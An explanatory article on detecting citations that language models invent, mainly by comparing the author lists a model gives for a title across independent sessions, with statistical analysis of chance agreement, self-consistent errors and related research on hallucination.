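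These percentages are rough because each depends on a handful of titles. If the rule were "above 0.5" instead of "0.5 or more", GPT-4's rate would drop from 11% to 8%, because one of its invented titles scored exactly 0.5. A 95% confidence interval for 1 in 30 is about 0.1% to 17%. That uncertainty alone would put ChatGPT's false discovery rate anywhere from almost zero to 31%. For GPT-4, the range is about 3% to 25%.

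The doubtful labels also affect ChatGPT's rate. The linear logic and quantum entanglement titles both passed the 0.5 cut-off as real works. If both are invented, the rate rises from 8% to about 19%.

The samples also seem to be slightly easier than the full sets they came from. On the 30 real and 30 invented titles, the author question has an AUC of 0.81 for ChatGPT and 0.92 for GPT-4, compared with 0.78 and 0.88 on all 1,000 titles. The actual false discovery rates at these cut-offs are therefore probably higher than the figures in the table.

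A filter like this rejects more real titles for each invented one it catches when the model seldom invents anything. If a newer model invented one title in ten, and the 0.5 cut-off worked as well on it as on GPT-4, the filter would keep 630 real titles and 10 invented ones out of 1,000, a false discovery rate of under 2%. But it would also reject 270 real titles to catch 90 invented ones, so three out of four rejected titles would be real. Looking up the low-scoring titles would then make more sense than deleting them.

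### The same idea in other tasks

Agrawal and colleagues hoped that their results would lead to better ways of generating text, with checking built in. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes such a procedure for factual answers in general. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them, and then revises the draft. At least one question in the paper's worked example is open rather than yes/no, since its answer is "Boston, Massachusetts, United States".

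Chain-of-Verification has the model answer each checking question independently, so that its other responses do not bias it. Agrawal and colleagues used separate sessions for the same reason, but they compare several answers to the author question, while Chain-of-Verification uses the answers to correct a draft. Chain-of-Verification could therefore miss a single wrong but confident answer, which the author question has a chance of catching when the answers vary.

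SelfCheckGPT, the earlier method that compares repeated responses, also does well on text other than references. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), it reached an AUC-PR above 93% at finding false sentences in biographies written by GPT-3. This figure can't be compared with the AUCs above. AUC-PR summarises what share of the flagged sentences are false as the method flags more of them. Random scoring gets an AUC-PR equal to the share of false sentences in the test, so it does well when most sentences are false.

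### Newer models and citations that recur

There appears to be no published test of the author question on any model released in 2025 or 2026, although one could be buried in a paper on another subject. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, from April 2026, still cites the original experiment for the finding that author lists vary for invented references. (It attributes the 77% rate of invention to Llama 2 7B, but that figure belongs to the 13B model.)

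The closest recent evidence comes from *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the 2026 audit of ten models. It covers smaller and mid-sized models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but not the largest ones. The audit asked each model to cite at least eight papers on each of about 100 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and to include only papers it was confident existed. The audit ran every prompt three times and searched three indexes for the resulting 69,557 citations.

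Citations that a model repeated across runs were much more likely to be real. The indexes had a match for 28.6% of the citations that a model gave in only one of the three runs, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in two or three. The pattern was similar for agreement between models, with matches for 16.5% of the titles that only one model cited, 87.4% of those that two models cited, and 95.6% of those that three or more cited.

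Recurrence measures how strongly a topic leads the model to a title, while agreement about authors measures how strongly a title leads it to a set of names. A famous textbook should do well on both. But a real paper that is one of fifty on its topic may turn up in only one run, even if the model names its authors correctly every time. A formulaic invention like "A survey on X" might turn up repeatedly while its supposed authors change. Keeping only the recurring citations would therefore tend to favor the best-known works.

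However, recurrence takes only three prompts to check a list of eight references, whereas the author question takes six per title, or 48 in all. But recurrence cannot be used on a title that came from somewhere else, because there is no original request to repeat.

The gap between 28.6% and 88.9% probably overstates how well recurrence separates real works from invented ones, for two reasons. The first is that the audit counted many real works as invented. It scored each citation from 0 to 100 on how well the title, authors and year matched an index entry, and accepted only scores of 80 or more. Of the citations it rejected, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. A second model with web search checked 75 citations in this band and judged 71 to be real. So more than half of the rejected citations were probably to real papers, with some details wrong. With a cut-off of 65, the share of Claude Haiku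 4.5's citations counted as invented falls from 56.8% to 22.8%. Some of the difference between one-off and recurring citations must therefore come from how accurately the model cited real works.

The other reason is that the audit also included prompts that gave the model a list of candidate papers and asked it to choose five. Papers copied from a list would probably recur, and they would also be real, whatever the model had learned in training. It is unclear whether the recurrence figures exclude these prompts. The overall figures seem to include them, because 42% of all citations had no match, lower than the rate for either kind of request made without a list (55% for "seminal" papers and 74% for "recent" ones).

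Even at face value, 88.9% means that 11% of the recurring citations had no match. The estimate for GPT-4 with the author question is also 11%, but the two studies define an invented reference so differently that the similarity means little. The audit also does not report how many real works a user would lose by discarding everything that appeared only once.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also trained a small classifier to separate matched from unmatched citations using only the citation's text, such as the number of authors, the year and the wording of the title. It reached an AUC of 0.876 without querying a language model. On citations from a model left out of training, its AUC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. The candidate lists may have made this task easier too, since citations copied from a list could have a recognisable format. But if surface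 features can work this well, a new test of the author question should include such a classifier to measure how much the model's answers add.

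## What agreement shows and when it misleads

Treating matching author lists as evidence that a work is real requires three assumptions: that a model that learned of the work in training also learned who wrote it, that a model that did not learn of the work gives varied answers, and that the answers are independent. Without independence, a match would be weak evidence. All three assumptions hold often enough for the author question to perform better than chance, and the exceptions follow patterns that help identify which scores to distrust.

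### Real works whose authors the model cannot name

Agrawal and colleagues reason that a model that can cite a work should ideally also have information about its authors. In their samples, 8 of the 30 real titles from ChatGPT and 2 of the 30 from GPT-4 had an agreement score of 0. ChatGPT's false alarms include "Thermal management of electric vehicle battery systems" and "Handbook of Imaging Materials". GPT-4's two are "Concurrent Separation Logic for Pipelined Parallelization" and "High-Level Synthesis for Real-time Digital Signal Processing". The samples are small and contain different titles, so chance may explain part of the gap between the models.

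Agrawal and colleagues' explanation is that a model can produce a title without having stored its authors' names. This is plausible, because the words of a title fit together and fit the topic, so a model can probably rebuild a title it only half learned. Names are harder to rebuild because nothing in the words "thermal management" or "electric vehicle" points to a particular list of authors.

A few of the false alarms may have another cause. "Advanced Logic Synthesis" and "Network Service Assurance" are short strings of common technical words, and a model could put them together without having learned them as titles. The score of 0 would then correctly reflect what the model had learned, even though the works exist. Agrawal and colleagues found such lucky guesses to be rare, but one would expect them among short titles.

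For some works, the author question has no single good answer. ChatGPT scored 0.61 for a web accessibility standard, 0.5 for a network protocol and 0.25 for a volume of conference proceedings. Committees write standards, and a proceedings volume has editors and many authors, so a model could name different people each time even if its training covered the work well. But GPT-4 scored 1 for the "Handbook of Automated Reasoning", which also has both editors and chapter authors.

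A score of 0 is therefore weaker evidence that a title is invented than it looks. Of the 30 invented ChatGPT titles, 23 scored 0. Scaling up to all 1,000 titles gives about 457 invented titles and 108 real ones with a score of 0, so about 19% of ChatGPT's zeros would be real works. For GPT-4 the figure is about 8%. One of GPT-4's supposedly invented titles, "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy", may be another false alarm, because the closest match listed beside it has exactly the same wording.

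A model that declines to name anyone also gets a 0. The published samples include only the scores, so readers can't tell how many zeros came from refusals. Changes in training could make refusals more common. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling a model in the question how sure it must be before it answers. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer would earn one point, a wrong one would lose nine, and "I don't know" would score zero.

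A model that is 60% sure who wrote a paper scores best by answering under ordinary grading, where a wrong answer loses no points. Under the 90% rule, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 and the model does better to decline. A model that learned to do this would decline in all three sessions, and the real paper would score 0. It should also decline to guess about many invented titles, so this training would probably reduce false agreement but increase false alarms.

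Agrawal and colleagues say that accepting an invented reference is arguably the worse mistake in many applications. That seems right for a reference list, since a reader can look up a title marked as doubtful but has no reason to look up one that passed the check.

### How often scattered guesses match

Suppose a model has never come across a title and could answer with any of *m* author lists, with probabilities p₁ to pₘ. Two independent sessions both give the first list with probability p₁ × p₁, both give the second with probability p₂ × p₂, and so on. The probability that they match is the sum

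C = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ².

This is the chance agreement, C. If two lists always match completely or not at all, C is also the title's average agreement score over many repetitions, because each of the three pairs matches with probability C.

With 100 equally likely lists, C = 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, so a match is rare and happens by chance. The table shows what happens when one list becomes more likely than the rest and the remaining probability is divided among other lists at 0.01 each.

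| Probability of the likeliest list | Average agreement score | Chance that all three sessions match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 73% |

When one author list is much more likely than the others, it accounts for nearly all of the chance agreement. For example, a list with a probability of 0.6 contributes 0.36, while forty others that split the remaining probability equally contribute 0.004 in total. The number of other lists the model could have given therefore makes little difference.

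The method works best on facts like birthdays. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that doesn't know the date has little reason to prefer one guess over another. If all 365 dates were equally likely, two guesses would match about 0.3% of the time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote both their paper and the one by Agrawal and colleagues. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

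A title gives the subject, often the kind of work, and sometimes a phrase that one person made famous. A model that has never seen the title can use these clues to guess who would have written such a book, and it guesses better the more it knows about the field.

Temperature also affects chance agreement. In the earlier example of three surnames, chance agreement is 0.46 at temperature 1 and 0.65 at temperature 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes the answers match more often without adding any information about the work.

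Long author lists make false agreement less likely. If the most likely first author has a probability of 0.6, and so does each of two coauthors given the preceding names, the whole list has a probability of only 0.22. The agreement score would not fall in proportion, because it also counts partial overlaps. False agreement should still be most likely for works that sound like textbooks by one or two people.

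### Invented titles that suggest an author

In the clearest cases that Agrawal and colleagues found, the invented title resembled the title of a real book. GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and, when asked three times who wrote it, named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman every time. They wrote a real textbook called "Introduction to Operations Research". For another invented title, "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", two of the three answers named John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic "Exploratory Data Analysis". If the third answer shared no name with the other two, the score would be 1/3.

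In both cases, the model gives names it learned from training data about a real book, because the invented title closely resembles that book's title. The agreement score cannot distinguish these answers from ones based on knowledge of the title in question.

The same thing may have happened with the one invented ChatGPT title in the sample that scored 1, "Design and Implementation of Digital Libraries: Technological Challenges and Solutions". A work called "Design and Implementation of Digital Libraries" exists. The one invented GPT-4 title with a perfect score was "Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach". Agrawal and colleagues list "Enterprise Modeling with 4EM: Perspectives and Method" as its closest match, but a textbook exists with the same title as GPT-4's except that it ends in "Method" instead of "Approach". GPT-4 had probably learned of that book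 and got one word wrong, so it is a little harsh to count the score as false agreement, though the rules require it.

Agreement may not require a similar existing title. "Digital Decisions: The Intersection of e-Government and American Federalism" scored 0.78 for GPT-4, and "The Economics of VLSI Manufacturing: A Cost Analysis Approach" scored 0.5, but a manual search found no similar title for either. The subject alone was probably enough to suggest an expert, though the published table doesn't include the names GPT-4 gave.

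A high score deserves extra suspicion when the title looks like a famous one with something added. A simple precaution is to search for the named authors together with the subject. If they wrote a book with a shorter version of the same title, the agreement probably comes from that book.

### Wrong answers that never vary

In the cases above, three sessions happened to agree, but some wrong answers are much more stable. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked language models trivia and science questions, once at temperature 0 and then 15 more times at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 repeats had the same meaning. Two answers counted as having the same meaning if a separate language program found that each implied the other.

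Agreement among 15 answers is a much stricter test than agreement among three. An answer with a probability of 0.9 would appear in all three sessions 73% of the time, but in all 15 only about 21% of the time. Most self-consistent errors must therefore be answers the model gives almost always, at least at the low temperature used.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between repeats were much less common in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so. Repeating a question therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

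They then tested several ways of detecting errors in four models. Semantic entropy, the method closest to the author question, collects several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. It separated wrong answers from correct ones well when the wrong answers varied (AUC between 0.82 and 0.92), but not when the errors were self-consistent (AUC between 0.36 and 0.54).

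Much of this drop follows from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected wrong answers that never varied, so a method that looks for variation was bound to miss them. The AUC can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers do vary, which makes them look less reliable than the stable mistakes. The experiment does show how often such errors occur and how other methods perform on the same cases.

The yes/no question has an advantage on self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues tested P(True), the self-judging method behind the direct query, on eight combinations of model and question set. It did better than semantic entropy on self-consistent errors in seven of the eight, with AUCs from 0.53 to 0.75, but worse in all eight on errors that varied. Those AUCs are low, but they suggest that asking directly can expose some mistakes that comparing answers misses. This may also help explain why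 Agrawal and colleagues got their best results by combining the two kinds of question.

Neither question set contained references, which could matter because a popular misconception about who wrote an invented title is unlikely to exist. With trivia, the model may have learned a wrong answer. The two 30-title samples also show no growth in false agreement from ChatGPT to GPT-4. Seven of ChatGPT's invented titles scored above 0, against four of GPT-4's. The samples are small, so this only hints that agreement may be more reliable for references than for trivia.

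### Inventions that training reinforces

Tan and colleagues don't settle what causes self-consistent errors, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) describe a process that could produce some of these errors. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In one common form of post-training, the model attempts a question several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it wrote in the attempts that reached the right answer. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, the model also becomes more likely to repeat any false statements in the reasoning that led there.

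In one example, the answer to a question is Mount Everest. While reasoning, the model also places the mountain in Arizona, then retracts the claim. Because the final answer is correct, training rewards the whole text, including the false claim about Arizona.

To measure the effect, Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on questions about stories and on trivia. They extracted false statements from rewarded reasoning and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of four options. They asked these questions at several points in training and compared how often the model picked the false statement before and after the reward. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. For false statements from questions the models had not trained on, it rose by 0.17 points.

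The models picked up falsehoods they had retracted about as readily as those they had not, with a difference of at most 0.18 points. The effect was strongest for questions that a model seldom got right, because the few successful attempts at a hard question get the largest boost. It also lasted through a second round of training.

Another result is relevant to refusals. After training had rewarded the falsehood, the models were less likely to choose "None of the above" when it was an option, with an average drop of 7.23 points.

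If training does the same to author names, a guess that once varied could become a fixed answer. An invented reference could then get a high agreement score because the model had been trained on its own invention, which would in a sense make the reference grounded. The score would correctly show that the model had learned to associate those names with the title, but it would not show whether the work existed.

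The experiment supports that conclusion only indirectly. Atmakuru and Goyal did not test references, and they warn that a model that picks a falsehood from a list would not necessarily produce it unprompted. They also found that the probability of writing the false statements rose by about five points on average, which makes the concern more serious, but the rise is modest. If the probability of a favourite author list went from 0.30 to 0.35, its contribution to chance agreement would go from 0.09 to 0.12. Repeated training on the same subject might have a larger effect, but nobody has shown this for citations.

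### Three sessions of one model

Independent sessions stop a model from copying its earlier answers, but every session samples from the same probabilities, which come from the same training. Running more sessions therefore gives a better estimate of those probabilities but no new information about the work.

Running more sessions may catch few additional invented references, because the titles that produce matching names in two sessions are the ones most likely to do so in a third. Suppose that one invented title in ten strongly suggests a particular author, whom the model names 95% of the time, and that the names almost never match for the other nine. Two sessions will then agree on about 9% of invented titles. If each further session were an independent check with the same 9% chance of a false match, three sessions would agree on less than 1%. Instead, three will agree on 8.6%, and ten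 on about 6%.

Extra sessions are still useful for titles where the model makes the same guess only some of the time. A guess with a probability of 0.6 will appear in all of three sessions 22% of the time, but in all of ten sessions less than 1% of the time. Extra sessions cannot remove false agreement caused by a guess that the model makes almost every time.

Checking an answer with a different model works better than asking the same model again. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error. Based on this result, they built a detector that also uses a second model's internal activity, which improved the detection of self-consistent errors in nearly every comparison.

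That detector needs access to the inside of both models, but anyone can ask two chatbots who wrote a reference, and differing answers could expose an invention. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, without web search. The three models gave different titles and years, all of them wrong.

Two models are not fully independent, because they learn from much of the same text. Hillier and Lieberman's textbook is probably in the training data of every large model, so a second model could easily guess the same authors for an invented sequel. A second model should help most when the first one's error comes from a quirk of its own training, and least when the title suggests a famous name.

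### Whether the model knows that it is inventing

GPT-4 often gave inconsistent authors for invented references and correct authors for real ones, so Agrawal and colleagues write that a model can "in this sense" be said to "know" when it is inventing. They therefore blame the way the model generates text. In their introduction they suggest that the root of the problem may not lie in training at all, but in their conclusion they say only that training is not the entire problem.

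The agreement score shows only how concentrated or spread out the model's answers are. Neither a high nor a low score requires anything inside the model that marks a title as invented, just as a die can show different numbers on three rolls without containing any record that it is fair. A person comparing the three author lists can learn that the model is unsure, even though the model may have named authors in each session without any sign of doubt.

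Both descriptions predict that most invented titles will get low scores, so the main result doesn't favor either. The exceptions fit the modest description better. GPT-4 gave stable answers about the operations research book it had invented, and scattered or missing answers about a real paper on pipelined parallelization. We would expect this if the score depended on how strongly a title was associated with some names. Someone who believes that the model knows must treat these cases as lapses. But Agrawal and colleagues carefully qualify their claim with "in this sense", and by "know" they may mean little more than that the answers differ.

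GPT-4's answers to the direct query are better evidence for their claim. Those yes-or-no answers do not depend on how widely a set of names is spread, yet the direct query separated real from invented titles about as well as the author question did. Something about the titles themselves must have influenced the answers. It might have been a stored trace of having seen the real ones. It might also have been style, since many of the real titles were well-known textbooks and many of the invented ones sounded formulaic.

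Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. On self-consistent errors, where comparing answers was useless, the probes reached AUCs between 0.69 and 0.86, so the models did contain some information about their mistakes that never showed up as varying answers. But the probes did clearly worse on these errors than on errors where the answers varied. A probe also shows only that someone with labelled examples can extract the information, not that the model uses it when it writes.

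The practical half of the claim does not depend on what "know" means. If an easily computed signal separates real from invented titles, developers can build it into generation, for instance by having the software question the model about each title before showing it. Filtering GPT-4's titles by agreement score is a slow version of this, and it would have removed most of the invented ones. So part of the problem can be fixed after training, even if it began during training.

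### What the statistical theory says about references

Adam Kalai has also studied mathematically why models invent things, and his later papers complicate the idea that generation is to blame. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study models at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Good predictors tend to be calibrated, meaning that things they give a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time. They prove that a calibrated model has to invent certain facts, even if its training data contain no errors.

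Birthdays show how the argument works. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about a birthday that appears there only once. A standard result in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, then says that about 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind will be ones the model has not seen. A calibrated model must reserve about 20% of its probability for such unseen statements. It cannot tell which of them are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so almost everything it writes from that reserve will be false. In short,

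rate of invention ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections.

The corrections are small only under certain conditions, which *Innovation* (2026) lists when it restates the result. One version assumes only that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Its correction grows with the size of the training data, and the bound becomes uninformative once the data are too large compared with the number of unseen statements. A stronger assumption about how often unseen facts occur removes this problem.

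Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on a CV, on an institution's website and in several indexes. Few references should therefore appear exactly once in the training data, so the formula gives little reason to expect a model to invent any. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references must have other causes, and they name limited capacity as one possibility. A model has to fit many facts into a fixed number of parameters, and may store many titles only approximately.

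If that is right, part of the fault lies in what the model stored. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim by Agrawal and colleagues, but it fits their experiments well. A model with an imprecise memory of a subject's literature would produce blended titles and then give inconsistent answers about who wrote them, so asking about authors would detect the problem. Better generation could stop the model from citing those titles confidently, but it could not recover the titles the model failed to store.

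Kalai and Vempala cite the experiment on invented references as evidence that models know when they are inventing, and see no conflict with their theorem. They argue that even an ideal model would invent facts if its only goal were to predict text. Predicting what a reference list might contain differs from listing works that exist, and training a model only to predict does not discourage it from producing a plausible title for a work that doesn't exist.

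Kalai and colleagues later related writing to judging. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen falsehoods, and the model has to say which are which. To turn a text predictor into a judge, they count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They then prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − small corrections.

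A model that misjudges 10% of statements will write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time. In this sense, writing true statements is harder than recognising them, because the model must implicitly judge every statement it could have written.

The inequality does not prove that a model which invents a title can recognise the invention afterwards. A model that wrote falsehoods 47% of the time could have an error rate in judging anywhere from zero to about 23%. The falsehoods in the test are also random, whereas the titles that need checking are ones the model wrote itself. A model gives most random falsehoods very low probabilities, but it must have given its own inventions fairly high ones, so many of them would pass the same threshold. The theorem also concerns the model's probabilities for whole statements, not its answers to questions, and it applies to models before post-training.

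Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of inventions after that stage largely to training and testing that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A model could be unsure about a title, as its scattered answers would show, and still supply one because it has learned that guessing scores higher than leaving a blank.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. One is to change the generation software so that it uses the signs of uncertainty a finished model already gives. The other is to change the rewards so that the model learns to decline more often when it is uncertain, without anyone having to question it. But in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, rewarding only the final answer made models less likely to reject a falsehood they had already written, so a model trained this way may be harder to catch by repeated questioning.

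## Asking about venue, year and other details

An indirect query can also ask for details other than the authors, such as the year or the venue (the journal or conference that published the work). Agrawal and colleagues suggest both questions but did not test them, and no one else appears to have published a test. The closest research measures how well models recall details of real works. *GIScholarBench* (2026), for example, gives models the titles of real papers on geographic information science and asks for each paper's DOI. Such research can show which details a model remembers, but not whether its answers about invented works would vary.

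### What makes a detail useful

A useful detail is one that a model can recall if it learned of the work in training, since otherwise real works will cause false alarms. The detail should also be hard to guess without that training, or invented works will produce false agreement. Finally, it should have only one right answer, because otherwise even a model that recalls the work well could give different answers that are all correct.

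The table applies these tests to six details. Several of the entries rest on reasoning, since nobody has run the experiment.

| Detail | Do models remember it? | Is it hard to guess? | Does it have one right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | The first author often, coauthors less often | Usually | Usually, except for standards and edited volumes |
| Year | Unclear | No | Often not |
| Venue | Mainly for highly cited works | Not in a field with a few main venues | Often not |
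| Publisher | Probably for well-known books | No | Usually, though editions can differ |
| DOI | Rarely | Yes | Nearly, though a preprint may have its own |
| Content | The subject yes, specifics rarely | The subject no, specifics yes | Specifics yes |

The best evidence on memory comes from *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025). Niimi asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to name five papers on each of 20 computer science topics without using web search, then checked the results by hand. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 68 described a real paper but got at least one detail wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

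For the 68 partly wrong references, Niimi compared the accuracy of each detail with the paper's citation count, a rough guide to how often the paper appears in training data. Titles and first authors became more accurate as citations increased, starting from fairly low counts. Full lists of coauthors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count.

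Niimi concludes that the model seldom remembers a paper's year and instead estimates when research on the topic was most active. His prompt could be a simpler explanation, since it specified "recent" papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. The model gave 2023 in all four of the faulty references that he prints beside the correct versions, while the real years ranged from 2020 to 2022. It may have copied the year from the sample or chosen a recent year to fit the request. It might do better if someone just asked when a paper came out.

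The results for author lists suggest asking only for the first author. Tang, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review*, also found that models struggle with complete author lists. When they compared only the first author, the share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's references that they could match to a real work rose from 51.6% to 55.8%. Asking only about the first author would cause fewer false alarms for papers whose coauthors the model can list only partly. But one name is easier to guess than a whole list, so false agreement would become more common.

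A DOI is much harder to guess, because it combines a prefix assigned to the publisher with a code the publisher chooses, often unrelated to the title. But models rarely remember DOIs. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model filled in database records for 50 publications. It left the DOI blank for 38 and gave a wrong one for the other 12, of which eight led nowhere and four led to other works.

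If three sessions gave the same DOI, this would be good evidence that the model had seen it somewhere, but different DOIs would mean almost nothing. There is also little reason to compare them, since anyone can look up a DOI and see whether it leads to the right work. Models with web search give the correct DOI far more often, 75.5% of the time in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), but those answers depend on the search rather than the model's memory.

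Publishers are easy to guess because a few large ones dominate many fields. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that models tend to name a narrow set of publishers in the references they produce, so guesses about an invented book's publisher would probably often agree.

When a question is about content, the title gives away much of the answer. If you asked a model in three separate sessions what "A survey on X" covers, it would describe X each time, whether or not the survey exists. The answer to a specific question, such as how many people took part in an experiment, is harder to guess. But a model can probably give such figures correctly only for famous papers, and someone who has only the title may not know whether the paper includes an experiment.

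### How often guesses about year and venue agree

As with author lists, the chance that two independent guesses agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. If a model has never come across a title and spreads its guesses evenly among five publication years, two sessions will agree 5 × 0.2² = 20% of the time. If it gives one year 60% of the time and two others 20% each, the sessions will agree 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of the time.

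The same calculation works for venues. Suppose a field has two main conferences, and the model names each of them 45% of the time and divides the remaining 10% equally among ten smaller venues. Two sessions will then agree about 41% of the time. With three main venues at 30% each, the figure is 27%.

| How the model's guesses are spread | Two sessions agree | All three sessions agree |
|---|---|---|
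| Five years at 20% each | 20% | 4% |
| Three years at 60%, 20% and 20% | 44% | 23% |
| Three venues at 30% each, ten at 1% each | 27% | 8% |
| Two venues at 45% each, ten at 1% each | 41% | 18% |

Guesses about the year are probably unevenly spread, because models tend to give invented references recent dates. In the *GhostCite* tests, 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were invented, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. The number of invented references rose roughly exponentially with the year. Models gave these dates while writing references, so their answers to a separate question about the year might follow a different pattern. But the results suggest that a recent date is a warning sign, particularly when it falls near or after the end of the model's training data.

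Models also readily adjust the year to fit a request. Zhao and colleagues told four models to cite only works from a given range of years. At most 2.6% of the references fell outside the range, but the share of GPT-4o's references that matched a real work dropped from 23.5% to 1.9%. The model could satisfy the request by putting a suitable year on a nonexistent work.

### Works with several correct years and venues

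Another difficulty, which Agrawal and colleagues point out, is that the same paper may appear as a preprint (a version the authors post online themselves), at a workshop, at a conference and in a journal, with a different year each time. Their own paper came out as a preprint in 2023 and in conference proceedings in 2024, so both years are correct.

Suppose a model has learned both versions of such a paper and answers with each version's year half the time. Two sessions will agree 50% of the time, compared with 44% for an invented title with uneven guesses. Asking for the year would then barely help distinguish a real paper that the model has learned well from an invented one.

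Counting neighbouring years as a match doesn't solve this. The real paper's agreement would rise to 100%, but the invented title's would rise to 92% if its three possible years are consecutive and the most common one is in the middle. Even guesses spread evenly over five consecutive years would agree 52% of the time. Asking for the year the first version appeared might be better, though this assumes that the model can tell the versions apart.

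Venues have the same problem, and answers about them are harder to compare. For example, "NeurIPS" and "Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems" name the same conference series. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, a person and a language model each judged whether details in generated references were correct. They agreed on all 56 years but on only 80% of 35 venues, with a kappa of 0.43 for venues, far below the near-perfect agreement on whether titles were real in the original experiment. A score based on venues would therefore contain more comparison errors.

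Asking about the year as well as the authors could still help. Suppose two sessions agree about the authors for 80% of real works and 10% of invented ones, so agreement is eight times as common for real works. If they agree about the year for 70% of real works and 44% of invented ones, that ratio is only 1.6. If the two kinds of agreement were independent, they would occur together 12.8 times as often for real works. But a title that suggests a famous author also suggests when that author was writing. The year would add less for these titles, which are the ones most likely to let an invented reference pass the author question.

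### Real titles with wrong details

The queries described so far use only the title, so they cannot catch a reference that combines a real title with false details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 references with fabricated information in 14 papers on computing education. One gave the real title and conference of a paper about online training for teachers, but every author was wrong and no paper in the proceedings started on the page listed. Another had the correct title, venue and DOI, but credited the paper to prominent researchers in the field who had not written it.

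The work in such a reference exists, so the reference is not invented in the sense used so far, but some researchers count it as invented anyway. *CiteCheck* (2026), for example, treats a year that is off by one or two as a minor error, but puts a reference with entirely different authors in the same category as a paper that does not exist.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 references that GPTZero had identified in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Neralla and colleagues tested their look-up tool on the same 100 references.

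| Ansari's category | What it means | References |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | No detail matches a real work | 66 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and false details are mixed | 27 |
| Identifier hijacking | A working identifier leads to a different paper | 4 |
| Placeholder hallucination | Template text remains, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 |
| Semantic hallucination | The title is plausible but does not exist | 1 |

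The 27 mixed references include some with real titles and others that credit real groups of authors with papers they never wrote, but Ansari does not say how many there are of each kind. He classified the references by himself and acknowledges that the line between partial and total fabrication can be unclear. He also emphasizes that every reference combined several kinds of error, but his method required a secondary category for each one, so this result is partly due to the method.

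The tool used by Neralla and colleagues gives another rough estimate. It labelled 28 of the 100 references "partial" and six "verified". On average, the partial titles scored 93.6 out of 100 for similarity to the closest real title, and the verified titles scored 98.8. So perhaps a third of the references had titles that were real or nearly so, although some of these titles may have scored well below the average.

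Niimi's figure of 68 in 100 is much higher mainly because he counted any wrong detail, even a page number, and examined everything the model wrote, whereas GPTZero's set contains only references that looked suspicious enough to flag. *GhostCite* cannot establish how common these references are in published papers, because its checker compares only titles and would pass a reference with a real title and the wrong authors.

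### Comparing the recalled authors with the cited ones

To catch these references, one has to compare the names the model recalls with the names in the citation. For example, GPT-4.1 produced a reference for Niimi that attributed "Switch Transformers: Scaling to Trillion Parameter Models with Simple and Efficient Sparsity" to Shazeer, He, Strope, Roy and Wu. The paper is real, but Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer wrote it.

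If someone pastes only the title into three independent sessions and gets the three correct names each time, the agreement score is 1 and the reference passes. The extra step compares each answer with the cited list. Here the two lists share one name out of seven different ones, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/7, or about 0.14. High agreement with such low similarity suggests that the work is real but the citation has the wrong authors. The three added comparisons raise the total from six prompts per title to nine.

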